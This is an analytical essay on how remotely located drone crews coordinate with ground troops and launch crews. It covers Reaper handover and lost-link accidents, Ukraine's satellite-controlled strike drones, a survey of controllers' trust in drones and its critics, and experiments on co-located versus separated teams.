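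Closer ties with ground troops also changed how crews saw themselves. One Reaper squadron adopted the vocabulary of fighter pilots, calling a "sensor ball" a "targeting pod". Cullen writes that its members did this partly to shape the "priorities, attention, and assertiveness" of crews. He finished his interviews in 2010, the year of the Uruzgan strike. After that strike, McHale complained of a "Top Gun" mentality among Predator crews in Nevada. A crew that feels part of the fight will work harder to understand what the soldiers need, and may also be quicker to see a threat to them.

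Talking more does not guarantee that people understand the situation correctly either. Elish cites a study of a case involving crewed aircraft, in which two American A-10 pilots flying over Iraq in 2003 attacked British vehicles they had mistaken for Iraqi ones carrying rocket launchers. Routines and abbreviations meant to give everyone the same understanding of events had helped to produce incompatible ones.

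The video analysts seem to have benefited least from this relationship-building. Cullen includes them in the network that crews worked with, but according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of a study by Michael Downs, drone crews and analysts do not plan, debrief or discuss a mission together, and rarely know one another. The two accounts are compatible if the contact consists mostly of chat messages during the flight. That would also help explain why crews at Uruzgan and Sangin gave so little weight to an analyst's doubts, because a text message from a stranger is easy to discount.

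### A drone crew thirty feet away

A crew can ignore people working nearby as well as strangers on another continent. *Using Ethnography for Understanding Team Decision-Making in a Time-Sensitive Military Setting* (Drury, 2005) describes two hours at a US military exercise. The drone crew sat in a shelter on a truck, and the team checking its video worked in a tent 30 feet away. Their task was to film bombers destroying buildings beside an abandoned airstrip.

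Seventeen minutes before the bombs fell, a master sergeant in the tent noticed that the video showed no ridge behind the airstrip. The drone, a small reconnaissance aircraft called a Pioneer, was watching the wrong airstrip. A staff sergeant called the shelter by radio, and the major in charge told her he was too busy to listen. The lieutenant who led the tent team then walked over to tell the crew in person.

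They still disagreed. Seven minutes later the camera operator said the ridge was missing from the picture because the drone was directly above it. The crew swung the camera round and found the right airstrip four minutes before the first building blew up. They had lost their bearings while dealing with a communications fault, their electronic map was broken, and they were converting between two coordinate systems.

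An observer outside the crew was right, a junior person could not get anyone to listen, and the crew invented an explanation that fit what they already believed, even though they were all within a short walk of each other. The lieutenant was close enough to deliver her message in a way nobody could ignore, which the analysts in Florida and Indiana could not do, but the crew still did not believe her. Moving the camera settled the matter, and the crew could have done that in a few seconds when the staff sergeant first called.

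Distance did cause trouble later in the same exercise. A command centre miles away ordered the drone home by chat, through intelligence staff who should not have been relaying flight orders. Chat messages were taking up to nine minutes to arrive. The drone turned for home with its camera still pointing at the airstrip, so people at the command centre thought the crew were disobeying. Drury heard three different explanations for the order. This was one incident in an exercise, recorded in handwritten notes by an observer looking for breakdowns, and it cannot show how often nearby teams fail this way.

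### Handing over an aircraft in flight

Most of the coordination that Cullen and Drury describe would be familiar to the crew of an ordinary aircraft. Passing the controls to another crew in the middle of a flight is more peculiar to drones. The delay in the satellite link, which makes these transfers necessary, is 1.5 seconds each way according to Elish, longer than the figures Thirtyacre cites. A transfer goes roughly as follows:

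1. The receiving crew sets up its ground station for that type of aircraft, with its levers correctly calibrated and an emergency route ready to send.
2. The crews make contact by chat or telephone, and the crew giving up the aircraft passes on its condition.
3. The receiving crew makes its own connection to the aircraft and takes control.
4. It confirms the transfer, checks the altitude and works through a checklist that includes sending the new emergency route.
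5. On the return journey, the launch and recovery crew also switches off the aircraft's satellite signal, which frees the mission crew for other work.

A mistake in the first of these steps destroyed a Reaper on 24 November 2015, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The mission crew were in Syracuse, New York, and the aircraft was in the Middle East or a neighbouring region when its generator failed. The crew worked through the emergency checklists, found that the batteries would last long enough for a landing, and arranged to hand the aircraft over to the nearest launch and recovery crew, which was not the one that had launched it.

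The new crew took control at 14:32, at 14,000 feet. The engine immediately went into reverse thrust and the aircraft stalled, falling 8,000 feet in less than a minute. The local crew lost their connection and asked the Syracuse crew to "take it back". The Syracuse crew took control by satellite, but all three flight control units had failed, and the instructor pilot could only steer the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The local crew then reported that they had not calibrated their station correctly for a Reaper. The loss cost the Air Force $9.9 million.

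The distant crew, in Syracuse, had done their part properly and were the last people with any control over the aircraft. The fault lay in a control station much closer to it. But splitting the work between two crews meant that control had to be transferred, and the procedure left the Syracuse crew depending on a check that only the other crew could make.

Transfers can go just as wrong over a short distance. On 7 June 2016, during a flight in Nevada, a crew from Nellis Air Force Base took over a Reaper from a launch crew at Creech, another base in the state. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the receiving pilot mistook a climb to a preset altitude for a malfunction. To take manual control, the pilot switched to the landing settings, which also turned off the protection against stalling. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot was absorbed in the handover checklist and missed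 the stall warnings until the sensor operator pointed out the stall. The pilot then added power without following the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground.

An earlier accident, in December 2012, also involved reverse thrust. A wrongly configured throttle produced it during another training flight in Nevada, and the pilot did not recognise the problem, according to the U.S. Air Force. Crews can miss a wrong setting at their station even when they are in the same U.S. state as their aircraft.

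A crash can also come soon after a handover without being caused by it. A Predator taking off from Incirlik in Turkey in August 2017 dived into a field 27 seconds after its launch crew handed it over. The new crew had lost their video, while the launch crew could still see the aircraft falling and tried to regain control. Air Force Times' *Electrical failure caused Predator's 2017 crash in Turkey* (2019) attributes the dive to an electrical failure that jammed part of the tail. Other losses are unrelated to the division of crews. Task & Purpose (2025) reports that a Reaper flown from Missouri fell into the Mediterranean in December 2024 because its propeller came off.

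### When the link breaks

A drone has two connections to its crew. The uplink carries their commands to the aircraft, and the downlink brings back its video and instrument readings. If the uplink breaks, a condition called lost link, the aircraft begins its emergency mission, a stored route that should keep it safe and eventually bring it home. If only the downlink breaks, the aircraft still responds to commands, but the crew can no longer see what it is doing. The crew is then supposed to cut the uplink on purpose, so that the aircraft follows the stored route and everyone knows where it is going.

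That only works if the aircraft has the right route. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* reconstructs, almost second by second, a case from 6 May 2017 in which a mission crew handed a Reaper to a launch and recovery crew for landing. The local pilot tried to send a new emergency route and announced that it had been sent. The only confirmation was a message that appeared briefly on the pilot's own display. The pilot remembered seeing it, and a recording shows that it appeared once, but the aircraft never took up the new route.

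Less than a minute later the pilot shut down the aircraft's satellite modem, which disconnected the mission crew. The checklist did not require this until after landing. Launch crews often did it early to free the mission crew and get ahead with their own work.

About twenty minutes later, while the aircraft was on final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink. The crew cut the uplink as instructed. The aircraft turned away from the airfield and set off along the mission crew's old route with its transmitters off. The mission crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft no longer needed, so it did not have enough fuel to complete the route. Neither crew could reconnect, and the aircraft crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

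The investigators blamed the interference and the unsent route, and listed two habits as contributing factors: launch crews shut down the modem early, and mission crews did not delete old waypoints. Neither habit would have mattered much if the new route had reached the aircraft. Elish discusses "practical drift", Scott Snook's term for the way efficient local habits slowly depart from written procedure. Snook was explaining how two American F-15s shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, so the problem can also arise without remote crews. It may be harder to notice with remote crews because the launch and mission crews do not see each other's shortcuts.

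A connection that returns at the wrong moment can be dangerous too. During a landing attempt in August 2023, a Reaper's automatic lost-link routine made it accelerate along the runway and take off again. Six seconds later the uplink came back and returned control to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle from the landing. The aircraft stalled within four seconds and hit the runway, the U.S. Air Force found.

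In February 2016 a Predator returning early with suspected engine trouble crashed ten nautical miles from its base. The U.S. Air Force describes the handover to the local crew as uneventful, but the crew then had problems with the data link.

In the 2016 and 2017 losses, the link failed while a crew in the region was flying the aircraft. The 2023 crash also happened during a manual landing, which crews normally fly by direct radio. A shorter link is clearly not always safer. But landing is the riskiest part of a flight and leaves little height or time to recover, so these cases do not show which kind of link fails more often.

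Accident reports also don't show how often transfers succeed, but a rough estimate is possible. According to Elish, one round-the-clock patrol takes four flights a day, which makes eight transfers at two per flight. The Air Force was operating about 60 such patrols, according to figures in C4ISRNET, which would mean 480 transfers a day, or some 250,000 between November 2015 and May 2017. Transfer errors contributed to the two losses described above over the Middle East and its surroundings, and to one on a training flight. The list of accidents may be incomplete, and longer flights would mean fewer transfers, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, nearly all transfers went well. The automatic landings that the 432nd Wing is adopting should make most transfers unnecessary.

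### The host country's permission

A Reaper has to take off within reach of the place it will watch, and the airfield usually belongs to another country. The officers running the launch site have to think about this, though the mission crew in Nevada seldom does. In 2016 Lieutenant Colonel Crystal Powers, whose squadron launched and recovered Predators for US Central Command, said the biggest problem for deployed drone units was "trying to educate" host nations. Many officials did not understand what the aircraft could do, and her squadron might have to reassure them before they would allow flights.

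The reassurance failed in Kuwait. After Iran captured ten American sailors whose boats had run aground in its territory, the Air Force sent drones from Kuwait to help with the response. The Kuwaitis were unhappy about flights from their soil so close to Iran. Lieutenant General Charles Brown, who commanded US air forces in the region, said the Americans had to "shut down operations" and "go back and mend fences", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

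The drone crews presumably flew where they were ordered to. Their mission was useful, but it damaged a relationship on which later missions depended. Critics of remote crews worry about this kind of mismatch between a tactical action and a wider aim, but the crew's location does not explain this case. A headquarters in the region would normally have ordered the flights, and a crew living in Kuwait would have received the same order. Crewed jets might have caused the same offence, although Powers thought that drones were especially likely to be misunderstood.

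### The US Army tries remote crews

The Army's Gray Eagle drones could have allowed a cleaner comparison between near and distant crews. The Army had long kept Gray Eagle crews in the theatre, and in January 2017 it began preparing a trial of remote split operations for the same aircraft. Operators at Fort Hood in Texas flew Gray Eagles by satellite at the Army's training centre in California.

The case for the trial was mainly about staffing, because most of the Army's operators were at home at any time. Scharre proposed a mixed model, in which some crews would still deploy and those at home would fly some of the missions between their other duties. Operators would keep up their skills, and the Army would get more flying from the same number of them. According to a congressional committee, regional commanders' requirements for airborne surveillance had grown by more than 800 per cent in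 ten years, and the services were meeting only 30 per cent of them.

Scharre saw no good reason for the Army to refuse, but one may be that soldiers also use their time at home to rest. The Air Force's drone crews can fight every day of the year without deploying, and C4ISRNET notes that this had left them overworked and under severe stress. Some of the inefficiency the mixed model was meant to remove may have been protecting the Army's operators from the same strain.

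The Army also limited the trial to units above division level, under its intelligence and special operations aviation commands. It had no plans for remote crews in the aviation brigades that serve divisions. This was consistent with its view that a division's drone operators should live with the troops they support, but it meant that the trial could not test that view. The flights over a training range in California could also show little more than that the connection worked.

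A six-month trial of the full arrangement was to follow, and its results were due to reach the Army's leaders in early 2019. There seems to be no public account of the results or of whether the Army adopted mixed crews.

### Ukraine's launch teams and distant pilots

Ukraine has meanwhile adopted remote crews on a large scale for cheap, one-way drones. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, watched a team from the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment in southern Ukraine launch the Zozulia, a drone about the size of a small car with a petrol engine and a wooden propeller. The team assembled several by headlamp, armed the warheads, calibrated the navigation and lifted each drone onto a catapult, then sheltered in a dugout while the catapult fired. Pilots who could be anywhere in Ukraine then took over by satellite internet.

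Because the drone destroys itself on its target, control is never transferred back and the drone never lands, so it can't have the accidents that Reapers had on their way home. A failed handover also matters less because the drone is cheap. The regiment's American-built Hornet, which has a Starlink satellite terminal, costs about $5,000. The Air Force could have bought nearly 2,000 of them for the price of the Reaper it lost in November 2015.

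Ukraine commands these units in at least two ways. Most of the best-known drone units belong to the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military. The 422nd belongs to the Ground Forces and fights directly under the 17th Army Corps, which holds part of the southern front. The 422nd supports Buchanan's argument that who commands a drone crew and where the crew sits are separate choices, because its pilots can be hundreds of kilometres away and still belong to the local ground commander's force. Some of its teams also fly small attack drones and bombers for the corps's brigades at the front, so the regiment should have a good idea of what those brigades are trying to do.

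Planning and flying are partly separate jobs. In the 1st Separate Unmanned Systems Centre, part of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Serafym Hordiienko helps to plan strikes up to about 120 kilometres beyond the front line. LB.ua's interview *Офіцер СБС Лерой про далекобійні дрони ППО РФ і удари по Росії* (2026) describes how an officer known as Leroy and his colleagues in the same unit work on longer flights, where they quickly rewrite a route that no longer works. Public accounts are vaguer about who approves an individual strike. In the 422nd it is presumably somebody under the corps commander, who has authority over both the launch team and the pilot.

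Ukrainians call these attacks "middle strikes". The term covers targets from about 35 kilometres behind the front, where the small drones run out of range, to about 300. ArmyInform's *Inside Ukraine's Middle Strike Strategy* (2026) reports nearly 350 strikes in March 2026 at depths of 30 to 120 kilometres, or about eleven a day. By late April, the state had ordered five times as many middle-strike drones as in the whole of 2025. Hordiienko says the attacks have reduced the number of Russian offensives.

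ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency, and Hordiienko was describing the success of his own operations. Ukraine was also attacking Russia's oil and gas industry at the time, so the results may not all be due to his drones. The agency's count of strikes does not distinguish hits on the intended target from near misses. It also does not separate drones with remote pilots from those with crews nearby, and some middle-strike drones still use ordinary radio links.

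The evidence that pilots work better from far away has a similar weakness. A 31-year-old member of the launch team, who goes by Honey Badger, told Farrell that everything was "a lot easier" than when he flew small drones near the front, citing better logistics, bigger bombs and connections that did not drop. He was in a good position to compare, but he was speaking under his unit's security rules, and the drones had improved while the distance grew. 15min's *Kovoti bus galima ir iš biuro* ("You can fight from an office too"), a Lithuanian article from June 2026, credits leading drone manufacturers with finding ways to move operators further from the fighting, but these companies want to sell the equipment that makes this possible.

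Pilots and local units should find it easier to avoid one another on middle strikes than on missions like those at Uruzgan and Sangin. There are normally no friendly troops on a road 100 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, so the pilot does not need a JTAC to report friendly positions. The riskiest part is probably the journey out, when the drone crosses the front over brigades that have their own drones, jammers and air defences. The launch team or the corps has to warn those brigades, because the pilot may not know who is below. Having the launch team, the pilots and the brigades under one corps should make this simpler. A unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces flying over the same sector would have to coordinate with a commander outside its own branch.

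### Who controls the satellite link?

The 17th Corps can give orders to its planners, launch teams and pilots, but not to SpaceX, the American company whose Starlink network connects them. If SpaceX restricted service in part of the theatre for commercial or political reasons, or a fault interrupted it, the corps commander could only ask the company to restore it. Every unit using Starlink there might also lose its drones at once, whereas a broken radio link normally affects one crew. Planners therefore have a reason to consider what the company will tolerate as well as what their commander wants.

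The US Air Force has a similar problem. Elish notes that Predator and Reaper signals travel through commercial satellites that the military leases from a private company. But Ukraine probably has less influence over its supplier than the Pentagon does, because it is a foreign customer at war, while the Pentagon is a very large customer in its supplier's home market.

The Russian army also threatens the link, but commanders can at least act against that threat. In June 2026 soldiers from the 422nd and Ukraine's security service destroyed a Russian system for jamming Starlink. Hordiienko told ArmyInform that the Russians were testing such jammers but had not yet deployed them widely. He also thought that a technical solution stayed useful on this battlefield for only about six months, so his assessment may already be out of date.

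The 422nd has kept some drones that do not depend on Starlink in the same way. It flies two smaller attack drones, the Ram-2X and the Bulava, each with a reconnaissance drone that finds the target and relays the radio signal. The corps could use them if the satellite service failed, but their crews generally have to work closer to the front, within range of the weapons that remote control was supposed to help them escape.

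Ukraine's distant pilots are also much less detached from the war than a crew in Nevada. A control room in Lviv would be more than 800 kilometres from the front in Zaporizhzhia, but Russian drones and missiles could still hit it. Its pilots would be defending their own country, and would share a time zone and usually a language with the soldiers at the front. If they understand their commander's aims well, these circumstances may be as much the reason as good communications. The Air Force could not reproduce these circumstances by copying Ukraine's equipment.

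## A survey of the controllers who call in aircraft

A remote crew can help ground troops only if the people on the ground are willing to use it. A JTAC who doubts the crew may ask for a different aircraft or take longer to act on its reports. In 2014 and early 2015, two political scientists asked about 450 US controllers and observers whether they preferred crewed or unmanned aircraft. They published their main conclusion in "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones" (Foreign Affairs, December 2017), and people who had flown drones or worked with them soon objected. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) replied to the first objections and gave more of their figures in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*.

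### What the controllers preferred

The respondents came from all the services. Some were JTACs, and others were joint fires observers, who supply targeting information but may not clear an aircraft to attack. They read about a series of imaginary missions and chose between a crewed and an unmanned aircraft. The missions were built around risks to the aircrew, the troops, the mission and civilians (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*). In a survey experiment like this one, researchers change a detail of an imaginary situation and see whether the answers change, which can reveal influences on a choice that people would not think to mention.

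The researchers found respondents by visiting bases such as Camp Pendleton and Fort Bragg and by contacting veterans' groups and social media sites for JTACs. They call the result a snowball sample, meaning that participants led them to others. The method suits a small profession with no public list of members. But friends and colleagues tend to think alike, so 450 answers gathered this way may contain much less information than 450 independent ones.

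Controllers mostly preferred crewed aircraft. When both the aircrew and the troops were at high risk, 63 per cent did, according to the Foreign Affairs article, as quoted by Askonas and Howard. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a figure of almost 90 per cent for cases where the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. The first figure may have been lower because some controllers did not want to put a pilot in danger, though the missions could have differed in other ways too.

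In interviews, controllers said they wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew close enough to the ground to be in danger too. They called the reassurance this gave them a "warm fuzzy". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an article on automation and nuclear weapons, points out that there was no evidence that such pilots performed better.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish between confidence, the belief that an unmanned aircraft can carry out a mission, and trust, the willingness to use one for it. A JTAC might believe that a Reaper can hit a machine gun 50 metres from their own position and still be unwilling to call one in. The distinction is useful, but the survey did not quite measure trust in this sense. It measured preference, and a JTAC who prefers a crewed jet may still be willing to use a Reaper.

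### Distance or an empty cockpit?

A controller's choice between "manned" and "unmanned" aircraft is weak evidence of how much the crew's distance matters, because "unmanned" covers both a Reaper crew in Nevada and an Army Gray Eagle crew living in the theatre. A controller who wants the pilot to share the danger overhead has a reason to reject both, since neither crew is on board. Moving the Nevada crew to an airfield in the theatre would not satisfy that controller.

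The aircraft also differed in what they could do. Foreign Affairs' *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) describes the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone's camera shows a small area in detail but not its surroundings. A controller could dislike that view regardless of where the pilot was. Anderson and colleagues add that the only armed American drones at the time were the Predator and two aircraft developed from it, so nobody could separate attitudes to remote crews from attitudes to one family of aircraft.

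In the interviews, the researchers tried to remove this difference by asking JTACs to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s and one with a pilot on board. The A-10 is a slow, heavily armed jet designed to support ground troops. The JTACs chose the one with a pilot. Askonas and Howard object that the question appealed to affection for a beloved aircraft, and that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. The survey offers some support for their point about affection. More than 100 answers named a favourite aircraft unprompted, and 48 per cent of those named the A-10.

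The question is still good because both options are the same type of aircraft, and the JTACs accepted nine fewer of them to have a pilot on board. Its weakness is that nobody had worked with a remotely piloted A-10, so controllers had to imagine how much its pilot would see. Many probably imagined the view from a Predator.

In the same answers, controllers did not favour an aircraft simply because it had a pilot on board. The F-16 received nine per cent of these mentions and the F-15 one per cent, while the B-1 and the other bombers were absent. Controllers worried that fast jets could not stay long, and that their pilots had too many other missions to practise supporting troops properly. One wanted an A-10 pilot because A-10 pilots trained only for this work, and said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". By that standard, a remote crew that specialised in ground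 support might do better than an F-15 pilot who rarely practised it.

### Experience and personal contact

Advocates of local command think that crews serve troops better when the two know each other. The survey gives a rough measure of how often controllers had been in contact with crews before directing them. On average, controllers reported having met the crews of crewed aircraft face to face beforehand 12 per cent of the time, and remote crews 6 per cent of the time. They reported having spoken by telephone with crewed aircrews beforehand 30 per cent of the time, and with remote crews 13 per cent.

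Controllers had about half as much contact with remote crews as with pilots overhead, but those pilots were usually strangers too. A controller who complained that the drone pilot was only a voice on the radio could have said the same about most jet pilots. The telephone figures are harder to explain, since crews in Nevada have telephones. Time zones, shift changes or a shortage of secure lines may have contributed, but commanders could address all of these without moving the crew.

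Some training already brings JTACs and remote crews together. Barclay's *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives* describes a school at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada where JTACs train with drones from nearby Creech. A JTAC there said that meeting the crews meant "we aren't just a voice over the radio". These trainees may find it easier to meet remote crews than any other aircrews.

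Macdonald and Schneider then examined whether familiarity changed preferences. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor experience directing an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference. On average, respondents said that 20 per cent of the aircraft they had directed were unmanned. Those above this average leaned slightly more towards drones (p = 0.308). Among those who had more contact than average with remote crews, the shares who preferred drones and who had no preference were both twice as large. The difference in support for drones had a p-value of 0.1146.

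A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups really had the same preferences. It is about 0.31 for the comparison by experience and about 0.11 for the comparison by contact. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so neither comparison establishes that familiarity makes controllers like drones more.

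They do not establish that familiarity has no effect either, because there may have been too little information to tell. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 450 controllers had a lot of contact with remote crews and six of them preferred drones, compared with 19 of the other 390. The share is twice as large in the first group, and the p-value is about 0.11. If four of the 60 had preferred drones instead of six, the p-value would be about 0.56, and if eight had, it would be about 0.01. When few people choose drones, a survey can miss a sizeable real effect or find an impressive one by chance.

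The snowball sample makes these p-values less reliable, because the usual calculation assumes people answer independently. The researchers also tried several measures of experience and contact, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that one will look promising by chance.

Even a very small p-value would not establish the cause. Controllers who already liked drones may have asked for them more often and telephoned their crews more readily. Special operations controllers had the most experience with drones, but for security reasons the researchers did not ask who belonged to those units. A better test would be to have randomly chosen controllers speak to the remote crew before an exercise, then compare their decisions with those of controllers who did not.

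### Critics with experience of drones

Askonas and Howard suspected that most of the controllers in the sample had hardly worked with drones, which were scarce outside special operations before about 2010. The average of 20 per cent is some evidence against this, and is higher than many of their readers would have guessed. But a few special operations controllers who worked mainly with drones could produce that average even if many others had never directed one.

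They also doubted that the answers about danger to aircrew reflected experience, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops. They argued that a remote pilot is better placed to ignore such danger. One JTAC had told the researchers that frightened aircrews "won't come". If so, a crew with nothing to fear should be the most reliable, although its drone could still be shot down.

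Some of the controllers surveyed had described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops. Askonas and Howard objected to this stereotype, and thought the researchers' Foreign Affairs article repeated the mistake by treating a remotely flown aircraft as a machine that makes its own decisions, when a human crew makes them.

Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had set out to discover why the controllers held these views, not whether they were right, and that they had not recommended risking pilots' lives to comfort soldiers. This is a fair defence of the survey, but their Foreign Affairs article had also urged policymakers to "reexamine their apparent commitment to an unmanned future". That advice needs evidence that crewed aircraft support troops better, or that distrust makes controllers and remote crews work together badly, and the survey collected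 neither. Askonas and Howard's friendly-fire comparison does not settle the question of performance either, as they acknowledged in their caveat about the number of crewed aircraft.

Anderson and colleagues, nine serving officers and drone pilots, objected that the sample included fires observers, who do not control air strikes, and Marine controllers, about half of whom are aircrew from crewed aircraft and might favour those aircraft. They also argued that a snowball sample cannot support the statistical test the researchers used. This is a strong objection to treating 63 per cent as the share of all JTACs who preferred crewed aircraft, but a weaker one to the comparison between imaginary missions, since people who know one another can still change their answers when the danger changes.

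Their main evidence is what JTACs did in the war against Islamic State. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to injure friendly forces, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Almost 90 per cent of the survey's respondents wanted a crewed aircraft in these conditions. Drones' share of the US Air Force's strikes in the Central Command region rose from about 7 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2016, even though more fighters had become available. Drones also used their lasers to mark targets for fighters' weapons more than 1,500 times.

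These figures show that JTACs were willing to use drones, which is how Macdonald and Schneider defined trust. They are weaker evidence that JTACs preferred drones to crewed aircraft, because the air operations centre decides which aircraft are overhead and a JTAC in trouble uses what is there. Anderson and colleagues explain the demand largely by the Reaper's small Hellfire missile, which could hit a man in an alley without killing everyone nearby. A controller who needed that missile might still have preferred a pilot overhead to fire it. Local allies also did much of the ground fighting in this war, so a controller who approved a danger-close strike was not necessarily close to it.

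The critics give a good reason why controllers might have been wary in earlier years. Since 2001, Air Force Predators had received less than 4 per cent of the training time per flight hour that fighters did. If controllers noticed the results, they were reasonable to distrust badly trained crews, and better training would be the remedy.

### What remote crews think of controllers

Crews also have to decide how far to trust the JTAC. Joseph Campo, an Air Force colonel, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members from 13 squadrons, and none of them thought the work comparable to a computer game (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019, *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*). Accounts from other crews vary more, and one experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits feared that those who had grown up with computer games might take killing less seriously.

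Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described stopping or delaying a strike because something "did not feel right". Joe Chapa, who also helped to write the critique by Anderson and colleagues, reports similar stories in *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, a chapter published by E-International Relations. In one, a JTAC under fire about 75 metres from the enemy sent the crew a 9-line with his own side's position. The sensor operator felt that something was wrong, so the crew compared the details again and told the JTAC he had given them "a 9-line for yourself". Another pilot recalled three strikes that would have been legal but made him uncomfortable. Each time he told the JTAC, who agreed to wait. He too said that he lacked a "warm fuzzy".

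These crews questioned a target before anyone fired, which the crews at Uruzgan and Sangin failed to do. But people remember the strikes they stopped more easily than the doubts they should have had, and nobody checked these accounts against recordings. The Uruzgan pilot also thought he was making the cautious choice. The accounts do show that a crew can challenge a JTAC from thousands of kilometres away and be heard, though a controller who saw remote pilots as gamers might have been slower to listen.

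### Has anyone asked again?

Macdonald and Schneider called their results a snapshot and published them after a war in which drones and controllers had worked together far more than before. They also published an academic article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. Anderson and colleagues asked to see the questionnaire and offered to repeat the survey among JTAC instructors and weapons officers, but there seems to be no published result and no later survey of controllers with the same questions.

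Researchers have moved on to people's trust in machines. The U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider* reports that Schneider and her colleagues received a $1 million Defense Department grant to study autonomous systems. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six drone operators in Lithuania, who associated trust with stable video and communications, a known manufacturer and a reliable procedure for when the link is lost. These operators were judging their own equipment, which differs from a soldier trusting a stranger to fly it from another continent.

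A new survey could have controllers rate the same aircraft with its crew on board, beside the runway or in Nevada, and tell them how well each crew had trained and whether it had joined the planning. If controllers rated the two remote crews equally, their objection would be to having no crew on board. If they preferred the crew beside the runway to a crew in Nevada that had trained as well and knew the plan as well, distance itself would be making them less willing to work with the Nevada crew.

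## Experiments on separated teams and on reading a commander's intent

A survey cannot separate the effects of a crew's distance from those of its training, aircraft and reputation. Experimenters can come closer by giving every team the same task, equipment and instruction and varying where people sit. Their experiments are less realistic, however, because most of the crews are students and there is no combat.

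The psychologist Nancy Cooke led two experiments of this kind between 2001 and 2003, with Air Force funding. *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* (Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation that drew on a study of Predator crews in Nevada. It reproduced the crews' teamwork but left out most of their buttons and dials.

### Photographing targets from one room or two

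Each team had a pilot who controlled speed, heading and altitude, a sensor operator who worked the camera, and a planner who chose the route and knew the restrictions along it. They had up to 40 minutes to photograph a set of ground targets. The planner had to tell the pilot about the limits near each target, and the pilot and sensor operator had to agree on an altitude and speed that would allow a usable picture.

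A team started each mission with 1,000 points. It lost points for the time its members spent with an alarm or warning showing, and for reaching waypoints or taking photographs slowly.

Twenty teams took part in each experiment. In ten of them, all three members sat in one room. In the other ten, two members sat in one room with a partition between them, and the third worked at a remote location. Everyone in both groups talked over headsets. The first four missions had nine targets each, and later missions had 20 targets and more restrictions on the route. The average scores were:

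| Mission | First experiment, together | First experiment, separated | Second experiment, together | Second experiment, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 239 | 282 | 289 |
| 2 | 340 | 327 | 362 | 372 |
| 3 | 378 | 398 | 409 | 439 |
| 4 | 446 | 420 | 419 | 437 |
| 5 (harder) | 338 | 378 | 359 | 335 |
| 6 (harder) | 355 | 360 | – | – |
| 7 (harder) | 357 | 392 | – | – |

Over the seven missions of the first experiment, the teams in one room averaged 358 points and the separated teams 359. Cooke and colleagues detected no overall effect of separation on performance in either experiment. Both groups improved a great deal over the first four missions, and both did worse when the number of targets increased.

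In the first experiment, the separated teams unexpectedly lost only 42 points when the work got harder, while the teams in one room lost 108, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02). In the second experiment, the separated teams lost more than the teams in one room, 102 points against 60, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Together, the results give little reason to think that separation helps a team cope with harder work.

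The researchers also wondered whether the makeup of the teams had hidden an advantage of sitting together. Three low-scoring teams in the first experiment had each worked together in one room, included both men and women, and done poorly on a memory test. Without them, the remaining one-room teams beat the separated teams by 394 points to 346 over the first four missions. This is weak evidence, because the researchers picked out the three teams after seeing the scores, and dropping low scorers from one side usually makes that side look better. For the second experiment, they recruited only men to remove one source of variation. This time the separated teams scored slightly higher in each of the first four missions.

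Ten teams on each side are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. In the last mission of the second experiment, the teams in one room scored an average of 24 points more than the separated teams, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 45 points in favour of separation to 93 points against it. The average team scored 81 points less in the harder mission, which had more than twice as many targets. Separation could have lowered scores by as much, and an experiment of this size might have missed it. The two experiments together are more reassuring than either alone, since the separated teams were not consistently behind in either.

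### Differences in teamwork and knowledge

Separation did affect how the teams worked. The experimenters watched for six useful behaviours at set moments in each mission. In the first experiment, teams that shared a room earned about 63 per cent of the available points for these behaviours and separated teams 48 per cent. The biggest difference came after the mission, when teams that shared a room tended to discuss how they had done and separated teams did not. In the second experiment, total scores for these behaviours did not differ reliably, but separated teams were again less likely to discuss their performance afterwards.

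People who work on the same corridor probably talk more after work, but the experiment also gave the two groups different information to discuss. After each mission, people in one room could see their own score, the team's score and both teammates' scores, while separated people could see only their own and the team's. A planner who can see that the sensor operator had a bad mission has an obvious reason to bring it up. The lack of discussion among separated teams may therefore be partly due to the missing scores, which commanders could easily supply to a distant crew.

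The experimenters' overall ratings of teamwork did not differ between the groups. Talking afterwards may have made little difference because the missions were short and the task stayed the same. A real crew that never hears how its missions ended might repeat a mistake for months.

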